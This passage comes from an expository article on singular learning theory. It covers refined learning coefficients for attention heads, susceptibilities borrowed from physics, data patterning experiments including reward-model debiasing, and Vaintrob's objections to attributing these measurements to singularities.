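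Another difficulty with calling these stages phase transitions is that they can be slow. They look short on a logarithmic axis, but the stage in which induction heads formed took 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it. Grokking can also take up most of a run, and readers have asked how such a slow process can be a phase transition. One suggestion is that grokking consists of many small transitions between regions with equal accuracy and successively lower LLCs. Almost any gradual curve would fit this account, so it explains little unless someone can observe the small transitions individually.

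### One attention head at a time

Murfet took the worry about too many transitions seriously and responded with a finer measurement. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) defined two variants of the LLC and applied them to the same kind of two-layer language model.

The weight-refined LLC is defined like the LLC, except that only the weights of a single component, such as one attention head, may vary while the rest of the network stays fixed. In practice, the sampler's random walk moves through those weights alone. The data-refined LLC uses the same network's loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code. Combining the two gives an estimate of how much a given head has learned about a given kind of data.

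The heads' curves were similar early in training and then diverged. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the types of head they had identified from behaviour: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which memorise common combinations of tokens. In the second layer, heads with a high LLC tended to have memorised more combinations, while those with a low LLC tended to follow simple procedures such as induction or matching brackets.

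They then measured the LLC on computer code, which is full of repeated names and syntax, instead of the training text. As they had predicted, it rose for induction heads and fell for heads that had memorised combinations rare in code. Two induction heads had almost identical LLCs on the training data, but one had a much higher value on code, which suggested that it had specialised. When the researchers disabled that head, the predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and other structural patterns.

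Wang and colleagues also measured the heads' LLCs on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple combinations of tokens. During the language model's puzzling third stage, this LLC began to fall in the first layer's multigram heads while it rose in the second layer. They interpret its divergence from the ordinary LLC as a relative loss of information about simple combinations. Using other techniques, they found evidence of a previously unknown circuit in which heads in both layers together predict more complex combinations. If they are right, the small overall drop in the LLC may be the net result of larger changes in opposite directions.

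These results partly answer the objection about localisation. In this small network, heads with different functions developed differently, and Wang and colleagues could distinguish them by their measurements. But they studied heads, which the architecture already defines as separate parts. The sceptic expects the behaviours that matter most for safety to be spread over a large fraction of a model's parameters. If so, the individual head may be the wrong unit to study. The measurements are also rough, and although Wang and colleagues think the estimates rank the heads correctly by complexity, they do not claim that the values themselves are accurate.

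### Whether the stages are useful

The sceptic accepts that SLT made some correct and non-trivial predictions about small transformers, but doubts that this makes it useful. Anyone who wanted to know when the language model learned bigrams or induction could have tested it directly at each checkpoint. Murfet replies that he and his colleagues deliberately chose cases they could check independently, to validate the LLC before relying on it elsewhere. He adds that some changes are easy to miss in the loss, and that researchers could track thousands of other quantities without knowing which one mattered. For example, the collapsing normalisation weights are easy to see once someone thinks to look at them.

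The induction head that specialised in code is a modest example in Murfet's favour, because researchers used the LLC to find a difference that they then confirmed by other means. It is still far from predicting how a large model will behave after safety training, the sort of result the sceptic says would change their mind. Murfet conceded in 2024 that the practical benefits had yet to arrive.

A more sympathetic reviewer of the 2023 agenda questions whether phase transitions should be central to it. The reviewer argues that SLT could help explain why neural networks generalise even if training had no transitions, but that it would need to explain how SGD relates to ideal Bayesian inference and how neural networks differ from other singular models. The transformer experiments address the relation between SGD and Bayesian inference only indirectly, by showing that a quantity from Bayesian theory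 changes along with some of what SGD produces.

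## Susceptibilities, and whether singularities explain the measurements

The refined LLC shows how much an attention head has learned about a broad kind of text, such as computer code. Researchers at Timaeus borrowed another quantity from physics, the susceptibility, to trace a head's role to particular words.

In a simple model of a magnet, each atom carries a spin that points up or down, and the magnetisation M is the sum of the spins. An outside field of strength h lowers the energy of each state by hM. The magnetic susceptibility is the rate at which the average magnetisation grows as the field rises from zero. Differentiating the Boltzmann average gives

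∂⟨M⟩/∂h = Var(M) / T

where angle brackets denote an average and Var(M) is the variance of the magnetisation without a field. An experimenter can therefore predict how the magnet will respond to a weak field by watching how it fluctuates without one. This is the fluctuation-dissipation theorem. For any other property of the magnet, the variance becomes the covariance of that property with M, which measures how far the two rise and fall together.

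In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) use a simulated magnet to show how covariances can reveal hidden structure. They divided a 20-by-20 grid of spins into three regions, with a wall between two of them, and measured how six individual spins covaried with the magnetisation of each region. A spin's covariance with its own region was between about 25 and 41, but its covariance with a region across the wall was at most about 1. Someone who saw only these covariances could work out which spins shared a region and which regions had a wall between them.

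### From magnets to networks

For a network, the posterior takes the place of the Boltzmann distribution, and a shift in the data takes the place of the field. Let h be the size of the shift, such as the share of ordinary text that gives way to computer code. An observable φ is any function of the parameters. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define its susceptibility as

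χ = (1/nβ) ∂⟨φ⟩/∂h, at h = 0

Here nβ is the inverse temperature, and β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. If ΔL(w) is the rate at which the loss at w changes with h, a small shift multiplies the weight of w by exp(−nβhΔL). Differentiating the average then gives

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The minus sign is there because parameter settings lose weight when their loss rises.

The two sides agree in a model with a single parameter. Suppose w is an estimate of the mean of some data, and the true mean is h. The squared-error loss is (w − h)²/2 plus a constant. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on h with variance 1/(nβ).

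- **Response:** The average of w is h, which changes at rate 1 as h changes. Dividing by nβ gives χ = 1/(nβ).
- **Fluctuation:** At h = 0, ΔL is −w. The covariance of w with −w is minus the variance of w, so χ is again 1/(nβ).

This identity is exact and holds whatever the shape of the loss. Elliott and Murfet note that Bayesian statisticians have long had versions of it. A network's susceptibility can have either sign, unlike the simple magnet's response to its own field, which is a variance and so is never negative.

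The theorem describes a distribution in equilibrium. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) analyses a learning system that, without regularisation, can leave equilibrium, and its susceptibility is then no longer well defined. Baker and colleagues avoid this problem by sampling a posterior confined to the neighbourhood of the trained parameters, with the same random walk used to estimate the LLC. They consider the quality of this sampling their main limitation. In *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) prove that the estimators converge to the true susceptibilities as the dataset grows, but the sampler introduces further errors.

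### Measurements on language models

Baker and colleagues used one observable for each attention head, the excess loss when only that head's weights vary. Its average is proportional to the head's refined LLC, so the susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the head's LLC changes as the data shifts. They shift the data by giving slightly more weight to one token in one context. Once each head's average is subtracted, a negative susceptibility means that changes to the head which raise the overall loss tend to make that token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility suggests that the head suppresses the token.

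They measured these values in the two-layer language model from the developmental experiments and put them in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then analysed the table with principal component analysis, a standard way to find the main patterns of variation. The first component explained 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and seemed to reflect the division of text into words. The second component explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in all four training runs they examined.

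The researchers already knew about the induction circuit, so this result validates the method more than it adds to knowledge of the model. It also relies on a small part of the signal. The method needs a separate set of samples for each component, and analysing a single checkpoint cost about $2,000 for a model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion.

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters, most of which had a recognisable theme. An asterisk used for multiplication fell in a different cluster from one used for formatting, while different variable names that followed a multiplication sign fell in the same cluster. The model's susceptibilities therefore depend on how a token is used as well as on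 which token it is.

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with the features found by sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability method that represents a network's internal activity as combinations of a few features at a time. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature. They warn against reading too much into this rate, because the autoencoders came from a different model, Pythia-70M, and because each token belongs to one cluster but can activate several features. The clusters stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, although repeating the clustering on those models gave only 241 to 358 clusters.

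"Spectroscopy" is borrowed from physics more loosely than "susceptibility". A spectrum records how a material responds to light at each frequency, and its peaks show where the light matches a natural vibration. A network's susceptibility is its response to a constant shift, so it has no frequency. Gordon and colleagues replace vibrations with statistical patterns in the text, and prove that each token's susceptibilities are a weighted sum of the model's responses to those patterns. They cannot compute the patterns for real text, so the claim that each cluster corresponds to a dominant pattern remains a hypothesis.

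In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the method to an agent in a gridworld. They argue that the method reveals changes during training that do not show in the agent's behaviour.

### Choosing data to shape a network

Susceptibilities predict how the averages of a network's observables will change when the data change slightly. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the weights on the training examples changes these averages by dμ = χ dh, up to a constant factor. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) choose a target dμ and solve for the smallest dh that achieves it.

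They first tried to control the induction circuit by changing the weight on the tokens that the second principal component had linked to it. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. With four times the usual weight, the heads formed sooner, and a model often had three of them instead of one or two. This is a fairly weak test, because anyone would expect a network to learn less induction when training doesn't reward it.

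A better test used transformers that classify strings of brackets as properly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not properly nested. A network could therefore score perfectly on the training data either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. Only networks that check the nesting classify the omitted strings correctly.

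When two solutions have equal loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find examples that would raise one solution's LLC more than the other's, generated more like them, and trained 100 new networks on each modified dataset.

With the original data, accuracy on the omitted strings averaged 0.31. Adding strings that were nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of the nesting solution, as intended. All 100 networks then learned to count, and their accuracy averaged 0.004. Wang and Murfet designed a second kind of string, with almost equal counts, to raise the LLC of the counting solution. Adding these strings raised average accuracy to 0.50, as intended, but not for the intended reason, because the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell most for nesting. They suggest that the change to the data was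 too large for a linear approximation.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score a chatbot's answers during its training, and tend to favour long, heavily formatted ones. The benchmark RM-Bench has an Easy part, where the better answer also has the showier style, and a Hard part, where the worse answer does. The researchers set a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Hard, solved for the weights, and retrained the model. In a second version, they set 15 targets, one for each level of difficulty in each of five subject areas.

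| Accuracy (%) | Original data | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three targets, the gain on Hard was about equal to the drop on Easy. The model relied less on style, which was the aim, but did not become a better judge of content. The second version improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but did worse on RewardBench 2. RewardBench 2 is the fairer test of general quality, because the targets came from RM-Bench. The weights also reduced bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter models of the same family, without being recalculated.

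### A change of sign instead of a divergence

In physics, a diverging susceptibility is a sign of a critical point. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) found a different kind of signal in networks trained on simulated physical systems (*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*).

Hitchcock and colleagues studied a transformer that learned to predict the motion of particles colliding in a box. They measured how the loss associated with its attention heads would respond to data with stronger collisions, a quantity called the susceptibility. Early in training the susceptibility was positive, so such data would have raised the loss. It then dropped quickly below zero as the network's error on colliding particles fell. The susceptibility of the whole network stayed flat.

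The change of sign is a useful marker that the heads have learned to handle collisions, but a susceptibility passing through zero is not evidence of critical phenomena.

The other system was percolation, in which each site of a lattice is occupied at random with probability h. On a very large lattice, a connected path from one side to the other appears abruptly when h rises past about 0.593. The researchers trained a transformer on 16-by-16 lattices that had such a path, with h between 0.35 and 0.6. For the sites that had to be occupied for the path to exist, the susceptibility suggested that sparser lattices would be better for learning about paths. Retraining confirmed this, as networks learned faster from data weighted towards low h and more slowly from data weighted towards high h.

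Nothing special happened near the threshold of 0.593. Hitchcock and colleagues think the lattice was probably too small, and they had not designed the experiment to look for critical behaviour. Even a divergence there would not have shown that learning has its own critical point, because the threshold is a property of the data.

Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, varied the temperature instead of the data and came closer to the signature from physics, a diverging susceptibility. In a mixture model, a low-rank regression and an overparameterised neural network, susceptibilities showed sharp peaks as the posterior reorganised, which can occur in a finite system in place of a divergence.

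### Vaintrob's objection

None of these measurements shows that singularities are responsible. Elliott and Murfet argue that the structured susceptibilities in Baker and colleagues' model are direct evidence of cubic terms in the loss. But a nonsingular minimum can have cubic terms too. Structured susceptibilities may not require cubic terms either. In linear regression the loss is exactly quadratic, yet their formula still gives different susceptibilities for examples with large inputs and examples with small ones.

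The mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob makes a broader case in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory* (2025). He accepts both the Bayesian picture of learning and Watanabe's theorem, but objects that researchers find interesting thermodynamic quantities in networks and then assume that singularities explain them.

Watanabe's formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. Real networks have so many parameters that the formula's error at a realistic sample size could be enormous. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee its accuracy is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. Vaintrob says that for realistic models, the argument that SLT is mathematically correct is therefore "true but boring". He grants that worst-case bounds are often far too pessimistic,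 so the formula could still be accurate for real networks.

Vaintrob also argues that exact singularities are fragile. The loss w⁴ has λ = 1/4, but adding δw² changes λ to 1/2 for any δ > 0. Real networks have many sources of such small terms, including finite precision and functions the network can only approximate. Degeneracy from exact symmetries of the architecture survives, but he considers it small compared with the effects researchers measure.

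The theory can still be useful when a singularity is fragile. In the example, the extra term has little effect until n approaches 1/δ². If δ is 0.001, a Bayesian learner with far fewer than a million examples behaves almost as if λ were 1/4. An approximate singularity can therefore describe learning well over a wide range of sample sizes, provided the effects that are large at a given size are clearly separated from those that are negligible. Vaintrob thinks the approximation fails in his two examples.

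The first is grokking in modular addition with a squared-error loss. He cites an analysis based on mean-field theory, which describes a large system through the typical behaviour of one of its parts. To a first approximation, a Bayesian network draws the weights of each neuron independently from one fixed distribution, and its answers are roughly right because the errors of many neurons average out. This distribution, rather than a basin around a singularity, determines the leading term of the free energy, which grows with the number of neurons. Experiments that approximated Bayesian learning agreed with the analysis's predictions.

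Vaintrob stresses that the resulting coefficient is not a rational number, whereas λ must be one. No measurement could tell a rational number from an irrational one, so the more important difference is what determines the coefficient. If the mean-field account is right, an LLC estimate can track grokking without any singularity being the cause.

His other example is approximating a matrix by the product of two narrower ones, as in LoRA, a common method for adapting large models with less compute. The Bayesian answer depends on the matrix's singular values, which give the strengths of its independent directions. ("Singular" here is unrelated to the singularities in SLT.) SLT gives a useful prediction when some of these values are exactly zero and n is much larger than 1/s², where s is the smallest nonzero singular value.

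In real networks, most of the singular values instead follow a power law, with the i-th value proportional to i^(−α) and α around 0.3 to 0.5. With α = 0.4, the thousandth value is about 6% of the first, and the next is almost the same, so there is no natural cutoff below which to treat values as zero. Vaintrob reports that imposing a cutoff anyway gives a free energy that grows as the wrong power of n. This is his most damaging example, but he states the result without publishing the full calculation.

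He acknowledges some possible replies to this objection. The singular values that depart from the power law might matter most, or low-rank factorisation might be a poor guide to learning in general. Singularities might also reappear in a smaller set of variables that describe the network better than its weights do. He compares SLT to the harmonic oscillator, which teaches physicists a great deal even though most systems are not harmonic oscillators.

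### The infinite-data limit

The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse had raised a related objection in 2023, that SLT describes what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, while the puzzle of generalisation is why networks do well with limited data. Murfet replied that how much data an asymptotic formula needs before it becomes accurate is an empirical question.

That is a good reply to Skalse, and the toy autoencoder supports it, since its posterior switched phases at roughly the predicted sample size. The reply to Vaintrob is weaker, because the autoencoder had only 18 parameters and its critical points were known in detail. The tests on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters don't settle the question either. Those networks have exact singularities by construction, so the tests were more a check of the sampler than of whether ordinary networks resemble singular models.

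### What survives if Vaintrob is right

The fluctuation-dissipation theorem would still hold. Plummer proves the corresponding identity for changes in temperature and notes that it holds for both regular and singular models. The clusters in Pythia-14M, the link between susceptibilities and the induction circuit, the change of sign in the collision model and the debiased reward model all rest on measured covariances. Vaintrob calls Baker and colleagues' result elegant and regards it as thermodynamics that doesn't depend on SLT.

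The LLC estimate would also keep a clear meaning. Let t be the inverse temperature, ⟨K⟩ the average excess loss over the best point in a region, and F the region's free energy apart from the loss at that point. Using the population loss, differentiating −log Z gives

dF / d(log t) = t⟨K⟩

The right side is the heat-capacity-like quantity that the LLC estimator measures. If it stays constant as t grows, F grows as λ log t, which is the complexity term in Watanabe's formula. If it drifts, computing the free energy requires adding up its values over the whole range of temperatures instead of using a single value. The preference for simpler solutions in the bracket experiment could still hold in a modified form. Of two solutions with equal loss and similar prior weight, the posterior would favour the one with the lower t⟨K⟩ across the range.

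If singularities do not explain the measurements, researchers could no longer claim that the LLC estimate is a fixed geometric property of a singularity. They could not use one estimate from a large network to predict the sample size at which the posterior will switch phases. Nor could they use algebraic geometry to explain why networks simplify or generalise when they do. Vaintrob says that in the networks of interest the estimate does not settle to a constant, even approximately. Researchers could check this by measuring the estimate over a wide range of temperatures.
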